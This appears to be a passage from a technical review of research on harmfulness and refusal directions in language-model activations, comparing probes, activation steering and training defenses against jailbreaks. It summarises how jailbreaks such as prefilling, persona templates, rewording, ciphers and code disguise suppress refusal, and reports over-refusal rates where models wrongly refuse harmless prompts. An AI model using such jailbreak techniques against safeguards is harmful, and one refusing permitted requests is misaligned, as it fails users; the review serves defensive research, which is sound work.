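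Part of that collapse could be due to a badly placed cut-off. A probe that calls nearly every prompt in a new collection harmless may still give the harmful ones slightly higher readings than truly harmless ones, and a simple accuracy score would hide this. But three further tests point to the wording:

- A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar collections, nearly matching the probes.
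- The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt and keep the rest, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B recognised only about 21% of the altered prompts from one collection as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to 96%.
- On the harmless prompts of XSTest, the probes raised false alarms 40–80% of the time.

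When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether each prompt was safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in every collection correctly, including the harmful collections on which the probes had failed. So the models had the information about harm, but the probes had learned to detect something else. It also means that the group an activation falls into, which Zhao and colleagues call a belief, may differ from the answer the model gives when asked.

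The probes don't directly test Zhao and colleagues' method, because they mostly read the last layer, whereas Zhao and colleagues averaged their comparison of token positions over the middle layers. But Wang and colleagues found similar failures in the first and middle layers. The clustering test is some evidence that the harmfulness direction represents more than alarming wording, because harmless requests that a model refuses tend to contain alarming words but still fell on the harmless side. The reply inversion task is stronger evidence, since adding the direction changed the model's own answer about harm. However, a direction that mixes harm with typical phrasing might pass that test too. It would be good enough for steering but would still give misleading readings on unusual prompts.

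### Following the signal through training

An untrained network is a useful check because it can't represent harm. Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi (2026) used this check in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, which studied 39 snapshots of Olmo 3 7B, from its random starting state to the finished chat version. For each snapshot, they computed difference-in-means directions for seven kinds of harm, using 1,000 harmful prompts of each kind and a matching number of everyday instructions.

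They scored each direction by its AUROC, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher reading than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

The random network scored around 0.9 even though it had learned nothing, because it gave each token its own vector and harmful and harmless prompts contain different words. A high score on this kind of test is therefore very weak evidence that a model represents harm.

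Pace and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words, keeping the meaning. For some kinds of harm, early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, they stayed near the maximum even in the random network, so the rewritten prompts must still have contained clues unrelated to meaning. The most informative test used the altered prompts from Wang and colleagues, in which harmful and harmless versions share a structure. On these prompts, the random network scored close to 0.5, and scores rose over training, roughly as expected if the model was learning to represent harm. When the harmless versions were also phrased differently, early scores were high again.

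The finished chat model also did well on the prompts with new vocabulary. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that there is a real harm signal, but it also means that a detector such as Latent Guard needs testing on prompts matched for wording. Pace and colleagues also shuffled the harmful and harmless labels 20 times and recomputed the direction each time. The average score was 0.51, as expected, but in later snapshots individual shuffles scored much higher or lower by chance, which is a reason for caution about single results.

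Zhao and colleagues asked whether safety training gives models a deeper grasp of harm or mainly teaches them when to refuse. In the Olmo snapshots, directions from about 100,000 steps into the first stage of training, long before any chat training, could already modestly change how often the finished chat model refused. Directions from after chat training were much more effective, and the largest single change in the directions came when that training began. A model seems to learn to represent harm from ordinary text, and chat training then seems to reshape this representation and tie it more closely to refusal.

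### One kind of harm or many

Zhao and colleagues use a single harmfulness direction, despite finding that the direction varies by category. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, instead trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, and obtained a direction from each probe.

In Olmo, the seven directions never merged. Those for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime, and drugs and weapons stayed fairly close together throughout training. The direction for privacy violations was farthest from this group, and those for hate speech and discrimination were in between. Chat training brought the privacy and hate speech directions somewhat closer to a general harm direction but didn't close the gap. Some of this pattern also appeared in the random network, so the wording of the prompts accounts for part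 of it.

A general harmfulness direction is thus an average over related but distinct signals. It will probably give weaker readings for kinds of harm that are far from that average, so a gate based on it might miss more privacy violations than violent requests. Using several directions could catch more kinds of harm, but it would require setting more thresholds and create more chances of a false alarm.

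Pace and colleagues also steered the finished chat model with these directions, on an even mix of harmful and harmless questions. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of the questions. Adding a harmfulness direction raised the rate greatly, sometimes to nearly 100%, but subtracting one lowered it only modestly. They take this as a sign that harm is one of several inputs to refusal, which agrees with the separation between recognising harm and refusing that Zhao and colleagues describe.

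Half of the questions behind this result were harmless, so a refusal rate near 100% means that the model refused almost all of those too. Adding the harmfulness direction to every prompt to restore refusals therefore has the same trade-off as adding a refusal direction.

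## The view that the harm signal should be read or trained on, not added

A direction can separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly and still work poorly for steering a model to refuse only the harmful ones. Some researchers therefore prefer not to add the harm signal to the model's activations. One alternative is to monitor the signal and block requests with high readings, as Latent Guard does. Another is to train the model so that the signal leads to refusal more reliably.

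### Why an accurate reading can be a poor control

Take a direction d of length one. How well it reads harm depends mainly on how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along it:

gap = d · (harmful average − harmless average)

What happens when a researcher adds d depends on the layers that come afterwards. If g is the direction in which the model's refusal score rises fastest, then for a small steering strength α,

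change in refusal score ≈ α (d · g)

A direction can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. If d is nearly orthogonal to g, adding it has little effect on the later layers, even if the gap is wide. If g is nearly the same for every prompt, adding αd raises every refusal score by about the same amount, even if the reading is accurate.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports one case where steering worked and one where it failed, both in the small model Gemma 2 2B. When asked for data in JSON format, the model wrapped its answer in unwanted markup. A single direction detected the markup, and adding that direction removed it. The model was also asked about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A difference-in-means direction perfectly separated these questions from questions about real things, but adding it made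 the model invent answers more often.

The angle between a detecting direction and a refusal direction does not show in advance whether steering will work. A low cosine similarity, such as the 0.12 in the Norlandia case, does not rule out steering, because Galeone and colleagues found similarly low values for behaviors that they could steer. The only reliable test is to add the direction and see what the model does.

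### Adding harm to an attacked reply

Kwon (2026) ran this test for harm in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, mostly on models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The attack, called prefilling, forces the model's reply to begin with agreeable words and leaves the prompt unchanged. It cut refusals of harmful requests in Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 100% to 3%. It was somewhat less effective on larger models, where refusals fell to 24% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 15% in a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model.

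Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so an attack on the reply can't change the prompt's activations, and the harm reading there must be the same with and without the attack. Kwon still had to show that the reading was strong to begin with, and did so with a probe. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe gave an average of 0.975 to the harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered under attack, and 0.055 to harmless requests.

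Kwon then added the harmfulness direction to the activations of the reply, at layer 12 of the same model. The model refused 48% of the attacked requests, compared with at most 7% without steering. It also refused 12% of harmless requests. As a control, Kwon added 24 random directions of the same length, which restored 14% of refusals on average. The harmfulness direction clearly outperformed a typical random direction, but the random results ranged from 0 to 60%, so at least one random direction restored more refusals. With a direction computed from separate prompts, the figures were 42% and 13%.

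The 48% figure probably understates how often the repair worked, because Kwon counted refusals with a list of phrases, and many of the replies that didn't match were harmless evasions. But the rate may be lower in ordinary use, because this test always used the most probable next token. When Kwon sampled tokens with some randomness, as is usual for chatbots, restoration in a similar test fell from 50% to 21%.

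Kwon also tried a more drastic intervention, replacing the whole activation at the start of the reply with the average for harmful requests. Refusals returned to 100%, but they did the same when the replacement was the average for harmless requests. Without this control, the harmful average would have appeared to fully repair refusals. Any sufficiently large interruption seems to stop the model from continuing the forced reply, and it then falls back on refusing.

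The place where the direction goes in also matters:

| Where Kwon added the direction | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 48% | 12% |
| Every token, including the prompt | 58% | 40% |

Kwon's explanation is that steering on the prompt makes the model represent a harmless request as harmful, whereas steering on the reply doesn't change how it represents the request. Even with steering on the reply alone, only a narrow range of strengths was useful. Raising the strength by half increased refusals to 74% for harmful requests and 28% for harmless ones, and doubling it ruined the text.

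In a wider sweep over layers and strengths, the settings that restored 71–83% of refusals also made the model refuse 40–50% of harmless requests. Kwon gives conflicting accounts of whether this sweep steered every token or only the reply, so we can't tell how much of the over-refusal comes from steering the prompt. No setting restored refusals cleanly, and Kwon concludes that the harm signal is useful for monitoring but not for steering.

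### A vector that did restore refusals

Another of Kwon's experiments suggests that conclusion is too broad. Kwon averaged the model's activations over the first half of its replies to harmful requests, once without the attack, when the model refused, and once with it, when the model complied. Adding the difference between these averages to the attacked replies restored 74% of refusals on new requests, while a random vector of the same length restored none. Refusals of harmless requests under the same attack rose only from 12% to 18%. The method restored 69% of refusals in Phi-3 Mini.

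This is ordinary activation steering, because the difference between two averages is a single vector. Kwon instead describes it as transferring the model's whole refusing state, in contrast to adding a single direction. The harmfulness direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, while this vector comes from comparing refusing with complying on the same kind of request. The result therefore counts against adding a harmfulness direction and in favor of adding a refusal direction.

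Computing a direction from the contrast between refusing and complying doesn't guarantee that adding it will restore refusals, though. Kwon also tested a weaker version of the attack, under which the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The direction computed from that split predicted poorly which requests the model would refuse, and adding it restored at most 7% of refusals.

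The harmless requests in these tests were everyday instructions. Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 59% of the harmless but alarming prompts in XSTest before any steering, and Kwon doesn't report how the successful vector affects those prompts.

Adding harm helps so little here because prefilling leaves nothing missing from the prompt. In the suffix attack that Arditi and colleagues traced, attention heads stopped contributing to the refusal direction, so steering could replace the missing contribution. Under prefilling, Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the forced opening, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. In the base version of the model, which has had no chat or safety training, the same block reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, whereas blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%.

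The attack therefore seems to work mainly through the model's general tendency to continue a text the way it began. Adding harm signal has to counteract that tendency, which is harder than supplying a signal that was missing.

### The same signal as a monitor

When Kwon used the harm reading on the prompt as a monitor, it caught every attacked harmful request and flagged no everyday instructions. These results overstate how well the monitor works, because the harmful requests came from AdvBench, which also supplied the probe's training examples, and everyday instructions are easy to tell apart from harmful ones.

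XSTest is a better test, because it pairs its harmless look-alikes with truly harmful prompts in similar wording. Kwon treated a score above 0.5 as harmful:

| Probe's training data | Average score, harmful | Average score, harmless | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench only | 0.49 | 0.21 | 12% | 0.79 |
| AdvBench and a second collection | 0.89 | 0.61 | 64% | 0.78 |

The first probe gave AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.97, so the fall to 0.49 suggests that the probe would miss many harmful prompts with unfamiliar phrasing. Adding a second collection to the training data raised the scores of harmful prompts, but it raised those of harmless prompts almost as much, and the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate the two groups, barely changed. Steering every prompt has a similar effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

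The probe scored most of the harmless look-alikes as safe, so it was detecting more than alarming words. But its dependence on phrasing resembles the failures on unfamiliar datasets that *False Sense of Security* reports.

Prefilling doesn't affect a monitor on the prompt, because the monitor takes its reading before the forced reply begins. Kwon points out that separate classifiers such as Llama Guard already have this immunity, since they also read the prompt. Jailbreaks that change the prompt can still work against both kinds of monitor.

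### Harm signals that return during the reply

Chua and colleagues studied jailbreaks that do change the prompt. They compared three kinds: one asks the model to play a persona, one has another language model reword the request, and one disguises the request as a programming task. For successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B, they projected the activations onto both directions. They did this first on the prompt and then on the reply:

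| Jailbreak | Harm signal on the prompt | Refusal signal on the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording | Below zero | Present | Strong |
| Disguise as code | Near zero | Near zero | Harm moderate, refusal weak |

These readings come from layer 27 of 32, with some support from the layers around it. The persona attack fits the account of Zhao and colleagues, in which a jailbreak blocks refusal but leaves recognition of harm intact. The other two attacks do not fit it, and a monitor that reads only the prompt would probably miss them.

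The single-direction view also has trouble explaining the rewording attack, because the model answered even though the refusal signal was present on the prompt. A positive reading along that direction therefore isn't always enough for a refusal. The pattern was less distinct in Qwen 2.5 7B, where persona and rewording prompts both had moderate to high readings on both directions.

To get readings during the reply, Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 reply tokens and computed two new directions:

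harm in the reply = (harmful replies) − (harmless replies)

refusal in the reply = (refusals) − (harmful replies)

The signals that the jailbreaks had suppressed on the prompt largely returned in the reply. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, but too late to change course. That is a strong interpretation, because a direction might separate harmful from harmless replies by their wording alone, as it might with prompts. They also plotted the signal at the point in the reply where it peaked for each kind of attack, which makes the return look stronger. The result is more straightforward evidence that a monitor could catch some attacks by reading the reply.

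The separation between harm and refusal also depends on the layer. In Llama, the two prompt directions overlap most around layer 12 and diverge in layers 20 to 28. At layer 12, the prompt and reply directions all lie close to a single axis, so a method that needs separate readings of harm and refusal won't work there. Qwen has no such peak in the middle layers, and its two prompt directions stay nearly at right angles through most of the network. However, its two reply directions have a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama. A layer that suits one model may therefore not suit another.

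### Training both directions to respond

Since some jailbreaks suppress one signal and spare the other, Chua and colleagues trained models to activate both whenever a request is harmful. Their method, HARC, measures the two signals as cosine similarities. The harm signal p_harm is the similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction. The refusal signal p_ref is the similarity between the activation at the post-instruction tokens and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the training loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

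L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

with a target m of 0.5. Suppose a jailbreak leaves p_harm at 0.4 and pushes p_ref down to 0.1. The loss is then 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and most of the pressure falls on the refusal signal. Once both signals reach 0.5, the loss is zero and the pressure stops. For a harmless prompt, the loss is

L = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

which pushes both signals down to zero or below. The same pair of losses applies to the two directions in the reply, so that harm which becomes apparent only there can still lead to a refusal.

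Chua and colleagues describe this as coupling the two directions, but no term in the loss links the two signals. They become associated because training raises both on harmful prompts and lowers both on harmless ones. Unlike a fixed steering vector, training can therefore move the two kinds of prompts in opposite directions.

The full method has two further parts. One trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests. The other, with ten times the weight, keeps the model's word choices on harmless requests close to those of the original model. The directions shift as the model changes, so Chua and colleagues recomputed them every 200 steps.

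They tested the method with four kinds of jailbreak and two sets of harmless requests, XSTest and CoCoNot:

| Model | Version | Attack score | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 0.430 | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 0.632 | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HARC | 0.133 | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Original | 0.618 | 4.8% | 2.0% |
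| Llama 3.1 70B | HARC | 0.064 | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Original | 0.523 | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | HARC | 0.148 | 3.5% | 14.8% |

In the two smaller models, the attack score fell by factors of 4.67 and 4.75. Chua and colleagues call it an attack success rate, but their appendix defines it as average severity. A language model rated each reply from 1 to 5, and they rescaled the average to between 0 and 1. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the replies were fully harmful, or that every reply gave only a warning or some general information.

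The smaller models became safer and refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts, which steering every prompt equally would be unlikely to achieve. At around 70 billion parameters, the method still cut the attack score sharply, but over-refusal rose on both XSTest and CoCoNot. In Qwen 2.5 72B, over-refusal on CoCoNot rose from 2.7% to 14.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it stays close to the original level.

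To test how much of the gain comes from the two directions, Chua and colleagues trained versions without the losses on the directions, keeping the refusal examples and the constraint on harmless replies. Averaged over three of the jailbreaks, the attack score was 0.233 without those losses and 0.120 with them for the smaller Llama model, and 0.400 and 0.173 for the smaller Qwen model. So ordinary training accounts for a good part of the improvement, and adding the losses on the directions roughly halves the remaining attack score. Training on refusal examples without the constraint raised refusals on XSTest to 24% and 34%.

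Disguising requests as code remained the most effective attack. Its score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in the smaller Llama model, which Chua and colleagues attribute to the prompt having no harm signal that training could strengthen. HARC is also fragile against attackers who can retrain the model, since about 160 harmful examples returned the smaller Llama model to its original behavior. Chua and colleagues didn't test attackers who know how the defense works.

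### Training on activations without a harm label

Activation consistency training doesn't need a harmfulness direction at all. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, started from the observation that a model often refuses a plain harmful request but answers the same request inside a jailbreak. The plain request can therefore serve as the model's own lesson. They trained the model to reduce

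L = average of |h(jailbreak) − h₀(plain request)|²

where h₀ is the activation in the original model. The average covers every layer and the tokens that both prompts have in common at the end. Irpan and colleagues found that training the model to reproduce its earlier replies reduced jailbreaks more than matching its activations did.

In models that reason before answering, the ranking mostly reversed. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared matching activations with matching replies on five such models, using about 100 pairs of plain and jailbreak prompts for each. Matching activations cut the success rate of fixed jailbreaks to 4% or less in four of the models. They then trained a separate attacking model against each defended one. It succeeded almost every time against the undefended models,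 but almost never against three of the five with matched activations. Matching replies was less reliable. This is a tougher test than HARC has had. Matching activations also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by a few points.

A plain request and its jailbreak typically share their last six or so tokens, which include the post-instruction tokens and, in a reasoning model, the markers that open its reasoning. Training at these tokens seems to settle whether the model will refuse before the reasoning starts. When Shah and colleagues gave models trained this way prewritten reasoning in favor of complying, these models generally still refused, while models trained on replies often complied.

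ReFAT, short for refusal feature adversarial training, takes nearly the opposite approach to HARC, making the model less dependent on the signal that jailbreaks suppress instead of strengthening that signal. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) subtracted the refusal direction from the model's activations on a random share of the harmful training examples, so the model had to learn to refuse without it.

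The models date from 2023 and 2024. In Llama 3 8B, ReFAT cut the success rate of automatically tuned suffixes from 27% to 13% and of automatic rewording from 30% to 12%. Training on the same refusals without removing the direction barely changed either rate. Llama kept answering about 97% of harmless XSTest prompts, but Mistral 7B fell from 92% to 88%. XSTest is a lenient check here because Yu and colleagues trained on 150 of its prompts and tested on another 100.

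### The case for steering anyway

Supporters of steering can reply that it works on a finished model without changing its weights. Setting α to zero restores the original model at once, and an operator can change the strength for each request. Training takes thousands of steps in HARC's case, and an operator who dislikes the result has to train again.

Their case also draws on evidence from the training papers. Before developing ReFAT, Yu and colleagues took jailbreak prompts that had succeeded and reset the activation's component along the refusal direction to its average on the original harmful requests. All four kinds of attack then succeeded much less often, with no apparent loss in text quality. This is good evidence that the missing signal matters, though the test covered only harmful requests. Resetting the component to the same value on a harmless request would presumably make the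 model refuse that too.

Shah and colleagues report the most encouraging result for steering. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's to get a direction, then added it to the original Qwen3 8B. At a strength of 10, the steered model refused almost all jailbreaks, but false refusals rose to about 21%. At strengths up to 5, false refusals stayed near zero, but the model still answered a fair number of jailbreaks. They suggest that steering might approximate the effect of training, though they had to train the model first to get this direction.

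HARC can also be switched off, which weakens one argument for steering. It stores what it learns in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that a developer can remove unless they have merged it into the model. Steering is still easier to adjust, but it needs example prompts, a suitable layer and a well-chosen strength. In Chua and colleagues' comparison, a gated steering method with its standard settings lowered the smaller Llama model's attack score only to 0.355 and raised refusals on XSTest to 28%.

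Reading and adding can also work together. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a gated method that adds a refusal direction only if a separate probe detects harm in the prompt. This avoids Kwon's main objection, because harmless requests are not steered when the probe classifies them correctly. But the probe's mistakes affect the steering, and a false alarm can make the model refuse a harmless request.

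## Can steering restore refusals lost to jailbreaks?

Steering can make a model refuse almost every jailbreak, but it can also make the model refuse many harmless requests. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a refusal vector to every prompt in three models of seven to nine billion parameters and tested them on seven kinds of jailbreak. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 refused all the jailbreaks, and Gemma 2 refused 99%. But the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered fell from 92% to 4% in Llama, from 97% to 72% in Qwen and from 82% to 6% in Gemma.

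Weaker steering would do less damage, but attacks differ in how much steering they require. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured the positions of successful jailbreaks along a refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B, with zero set at the average position of plain harmful requests that the model answers. Prompts with an automatically tuned suffix averaged −26, and prompts found by a genetic search averaged −75. Prompts at lower positions needed stronger steering before the model refused. Everyday instructions averaged −51, between those two averages, so position along this direction alone can't show which prompts should be steered.

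Adding the same vector to every prompt also transfers poorly between models. Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested Surgical, a method that adjusts the refusal vector to avoid false refusals and then adds it to every prompt. It raised refusals of jailbreaks from 30% to 79% in Gemma 2 9B, but the rate in Qwen 2.5 7B stayed at about 40%.

### Adding a harm reading to the worked example

In the earlier one-axis example, the model refused any request with a refusal reading above 3. A jailbroken request and a harmless but alarming one both had a reading of 2, so adding the same amount to every reading could not separate them. Suppose a probe also gives each request a harm reading between 0 and 1, and the operator adds 2 to the refusal reading only when the harm reading is above 0.5. The table includes two more jailbreaks, one that lowers the refusal reading further and one that disguises the request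 so that its harm reading is low.

| Request | Refusal reading | Harm reading | Push of 2 on every request | Gated push of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 2 | 0.8 | 4, refused | 4, refused |
| Deeper jailbreak | −1 | 0.8 | 1, answered | 1, answered |
| Disguised jailbreak | 2 | 0.2 | 4, refused | 2, answered |
| Harmless but alarming | 2 | 0.3 | 4, refused | 2, answered |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5, answered | 0.5, answered |

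With the gate, the model answers the alarming request again. The operator can also use a stronger push, because harmless requests no longer receive it. A gated push of 5 would raise the deeper jailbreak to 4. Without the gate, the same push would also raise the ordinary request to 5.5, and the model would refuse it.

Steering every request stopped the disguised jailbreak, but the gate lets it through. Lowering the cut-off to 0.15 would catch it, but would also steer the alarming request.

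The published gated methods follow this scheme. Each adds a refusal vector r, multiplied by a number g that depends on the prompt:

h' = h + g(h) r

They differ mainly in how they compute g.

### CAST, an on/off switch

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced conditional activation steering, or CAST. It uses a refusal vector and a condition vector c, which represents a kind of prompt. To build a condition vector for harm, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories, and matched them with everyday instructions. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens, then took the direction along which the averages from both sets together varied most, rather than the difference in means.

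When a prompt arrives, the software compares its activation with the projection of that activation onto c. Leaving aside a small nonlinear adjustment, this amounts to taking the cosine similarity and dropping its sign:

g = α if |cos(h, c)| is on the harmful side of a threshold θ, and g = 0 otherwise

The harmful side can be above or below the threshold θ. An automatic search picks the layer, the threshold and the side that best separate the two groups of training prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model built on Llama 3 8B, steering turns on when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048, and it stays on for the rest of the reply.

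An operator can combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal advice. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one subject, which could suit a health assistant.

Lee and colleagues tested the harm condition on 450 harmful prompts and 500 everyday instructions:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
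| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 46% → 91% | 0% → 2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53% → 86% | 5% → 6% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19% → 83% | 1% → 2% |

These gains are large and come with few drawbacks, but the harmful prompts were plain requests without jailbreaks, and the models refused too few of them before steering. Llama 3.1 8B refused 76% of the same prompts without steering. The test therefore shows that a gate can strengthen weak refusals, but not that it can withstand an attack. When Zhao, Guo and colleagues tried CAST on jailbreaks, it barely helped Qwen 2.5. They blame the condition vector, which comes from plain harmful prompts and may not detect a jailbreak that resembles a harmless prompt.

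### AdaSteer, two readings and one axis

AdaSteer computes a strength for each prompt instead of switching a fixed one on or off. It starts from three groups of prompts, none of them jailbreaks: harmful requests that the model refuses, harmful requests that it answers, and harmless requests that it answers. The harmless ones come from OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that models often refuse. Subtracting group averages gives two directions:

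r = (refused harmful) − (answered harmful)

d = (answered harmless) − (answered harmful)

The direction r is computed from two groups of harmful prompts, so harmfulness is held constant and only refusal varies between them. For d, the model answered both groups, which differ in harmfulness. The method of Arditi and colleagues could not vary these two properties separately. Because d points towards harmlessness, it is a harmfulness direction with the sign reversed.

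Let μ be the average activation of the harmful requests that the model answers. A new prompt then has a position on each axis, and each position sets a strength:

p_r = (h − μ) · r  and  λ_r = w_r p_r + b_r

p_d = (h − μ) · d  and  λ_c = w_c p_d + b_c

The researchers fitted the first line to harmful requests that the model had answered. They steered the model at different strengths on each request and recorded the strength that made it refuse, along with the prompt's starting position. They fitted the second line to harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, recording the strength that made it answer. They call the procedure logistic regression, although both formulas are straight lines. They also set upper and lower limits on the strengths to keep the text coherent.

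The steering step looks like a push along two directions:

h' = h + λ_r r + λ_c v

But the second vector, v, is not d. Equation 9 of the paper defines it as

v = r (r · d)

The part in brackets is a single number. If we call it k, then v = kr, which is parallel to r at every layer, and the whole step reduces to

h' = h + (λ_r + kλ_c) r

AdaSteer measures harmfulness along a separate axis but steers only along the refusal axis. The researchers check that adding v makes the model more willing to answer, and reverse its sign if it doesn't, so the second term works against the first. AdaSteer therefore avoids the difficulty Kwon had when adding a harmfulness direction itself.

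Unlike CAST's g, this one can be negative. When a prompt falls well on the harmless side, the method steers the model away from refusal, so it can remove false refusals the model would make without steering. But if an attack makes a harmful request look harmless, this steering would help the attacker.

### AdaSteer on seven attacks

Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested three models on seven attacks, using about 100 harmful requests for each. The attacks were a persona template, prompts found by genetic search, tuned suffixes, ciphers, other encodings, translation into less common languages, and rewriting the request as a task about code or a document. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and from OKTest, a similar set of 300 safe questions containing alarming words.

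| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless but alarming prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% → 92% | 94% → 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41% → 92% | 95% → 91% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30% → 86% | 86% → 93% |

Llama and Gemma refused far more jailbreaks and fewer harmless prompts. Steering by a fixed amount along a refusal direction rarely improves both, so this is good evidence that the second reading helps.

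Some details make the gain look a little larger than it is. The unsteered rates listed for Llama's seven attacks average 45%, not 38%, so at least one of those figures is wrong. GPT-4o judged only whether each reply explicitly rejected the request, so a confused answer to a ciphered request would count as a failure to refuse even if it helped nobody. The models refused none of the ciphered requests before steering and 75–88% of them with steering.

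The method needs little data. The researchers used 15 answered harmful requests for Llama, 13 for Qwen and only 5 for Gemma, with equal numbers in the other two groups. They then tuned the fitted lines on additional harmless prompts and four popular jailbreak templates. Those templates are similar in style to the persona attack in the final test, but most of the other attacks are quite different.

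The researchers also removed parts of the method. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of jailbreaks refused and the second is the share of harmless but alarming prompts answered:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92% / 98% | 92% / 91% | 86% / 93% |
| Without λ_r r | 40% / 99% | 46% / 97% | 57% / 89% |
| Without λ_c v | 92% / 74% | 93% / 80% | 92% / 90% |
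| With −r in place of v | 92% / 95% | 87% / 91% | 91% / 97% |

The refusal term provides most of the defense, and the harm term protects harmless prompts, especially in Llama and Qwen. The last row of the table suggests that the method needs the second reading but not a separate harm direction, although Zhao, Guo and colleagues conclude that steering needs both directions. Replacing v with a reversed refusal vector works nearly as well in Llama and Qwen, and in Gemma it does better on both measures, though everyday answers get slightly worse. This would be expected if v was already parallel to r.

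That reading is weakest in Qwen, where jailbreaks and harmless prompts have similar positions on the harm axis. The researchers attribute Qwen's good result to the extra tuning, and Qwen is also the only model that answered fewer harmless prompts than before. The version without the refusal term shows that a negative push can reduce refusals. In Qwen, refusals of the persona template fell from 92% to 25%, although refusals of several other attacks rose. In the full method, the refusal term brought them up to 100%.

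### AlphaSteer, a map that is near zero on harmless prompts

AlphaSteer has no threshold and no separate harmfulness direction. It multiplies the activation by a matrix Δ and adds the result:

h' = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to r for harmful ones. They handle the harmless prompts first, using the null space of a sample of harmless activations. This is the set of vectors x for which x · h = 0 for every activation h in the sample. If every row of Δ lies in this null space, Δh is zero for the whole sample.

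Suppose activations had three numbers and the third was always 0 for harmless prompts, as in (3, 5, 0) and (1, 2, 0). The null space is then the third axis. A matrix P that keeps the third number and sets the others to 0 turns every harmless activation into (0, 0, 0) and a harmful activation of (2, 1, 4) into (0, 0, 4). A second matrix can send (0, 0, 4) to r without affecting harmless prompts, because P has already set their activations to zero. A jailbreak with a third number of 3 would get three quarters of r, and one that lowered the third number to 0 would get no steering.

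For a real model, the researchers place the harmless activations side by side as the columns of a matrix H and compute the eigenvectors of HHᵀ. Each eigenvalue measures how far the harmless activations extend along its eigenvector. Collecting the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero in a matrix U gives

P = UUᵀ

They then write Δ = MP and find the M that minimises

|MPH_m − R| + β|MP|

where H_m holds the activations of harmful prompts, every column of R is the refusal vector r, and β sets a penalty against overfitting. A direct formula gives the answer, so no gradual training is necessary. Because the columns of R are identical, the solution simplifies to

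Δh = (w · h) r

for a single vector w in the null space. AlphaSteer is thus another method of the form h' = h + g(h) r, with g = λ(w · h). It takes a linear reading of the prompt and uses that reading directly as the strength. The null-space constraint keeps the reading near zero on harmless prompts.

Steering still pushes harmless activations a little, because real ones extend at least slightly in almost every direction and the researchers treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. The constraint also covers only prompts that resemble the harmless sample, so an unusual harmless request could have a large component in the supposed null space and receive a larger push.

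On their benchmarks, the approximation held up well:

| Model | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 92% | 92% → 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21% → 97% | 97% → 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% → 98% | 82% → 79% |

With AlphaSteer, scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed within three points of the originals. Its weakest result was on cipher jailbreaks in Llama, where refusals rose from 0% to 63%. AlphaSteer is designed not to steer harmless prompts, so it leaves a model's existing over-refusal roughly unchanged. Gemma still refused about a fifth of XSTest prompts, whereas AdaSteer reduced Gemma's false refusals.

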